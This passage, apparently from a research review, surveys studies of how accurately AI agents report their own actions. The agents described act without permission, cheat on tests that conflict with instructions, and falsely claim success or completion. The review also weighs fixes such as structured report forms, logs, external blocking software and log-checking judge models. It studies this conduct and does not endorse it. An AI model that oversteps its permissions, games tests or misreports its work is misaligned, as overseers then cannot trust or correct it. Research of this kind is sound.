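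Across 1,081 violations by three of the models, 70% of the reports were false when the agent had asked for permission after acting, compared with 8% when it hadn't. Fayyazi and colleagues call these reports lies, since the agents had the facts in their context. But after the refusal, the agent in the example reasoned as though the shutdown had never happened, so it may have been confused rather than trying to deceive. A saved context can show that the agent had the information it needed for a true report, but not why the report was false.

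### What makes reports more accurate

Some of the most accurate reports have come from asking agents for evidence in a fixed format. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined 3,600 responses from six models after a tool had failed. Agents falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses to an ordinary request and 9.3% when the prompt also told them to be transparent. When they had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action, the rate fell to 0.8%. The form changed several things at once, so the study can't show which change helped.

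Fayyazi and colleagues tested their own versions of both prompts in October 2026 and got much less consistent results. The table shows the share of false reports after an agent acted without permission and then asked for it.

| Model | Ordinary request | Transparency instruction | Four-part form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 76% | 34% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 84% | 75% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 77% | 73% |

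In gpt-oss's other violations, the form raised the rate of false reports from 13% to 40%. Reminding the agents to check their reports against their actions increased false reports, and giving them an accurate activity log lowered the rate only from 80% to 71%.

The researchers suggest that the form's effect depends on how clearly a model's internal signals indicate the fact that decided whether the action was allowed. The form helped most in Muse, where they measured the clearest signals, and did harm in gpt-oss, where the signals were almost absent. If a model hasn't detected that it broke a rule, a request for evidence may lead it to defend what it did. This pattern held across all four models tested, but that is a small sample, and the tests covered only reports written after unauthorised actions.

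*PRIME* (2026) found that showing an agent its own records was not enough to prevent unsupported conclusions. Its tasks required agents to check evidence before reporting a conclusion. A standard agent made unsupported reports at a rate of 13.0%. The rate was 26.7% for an agent that could see the requirements and a ledger of the evidence it had checked, and zero when software outside the agent blocked any conclusion that lacked the required checks.

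Training may make agents' accounts more reliable, but the evidence so far is limited. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models were released after that change, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Without a comparison version that lacked the new training, we can't tell whether the training helped a little or not at all.

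Another method trains a model to add a "confession" after its answer and rewards the confession for honesty, separately from the answer. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a simpler version, in which the model was prompted to write the self-report in the same output as its answer, and found that the self-report mirrored the answer's prose. This doesn't settle whether a trained confession would add more.

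Newer models seem more forthcoming in at least one situation. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on tasks where the instructions conflicted with the tests. Among agents that didn't cheat, the share of reports mentioning the conflict rose from 54.6% for versions released before July 2026 to 87.2% for later ones. After correcting for disclosures that their keyword search had missed, the researchers estimated that about 51% of agents that cheated mentioned the conflict, compared with about 83% of those that didn't.

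A second model can check the report, but it also needs the log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges take confident closing language as evidence that the work is complete. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the report and the log. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them. Their detector, which uses the same model to compare each claim with the log, caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

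The harness can attach its own list of opened and unopened sources to the report, so checking which sources an agent opened doesn't require a model. The agent can then explain how it used each one.
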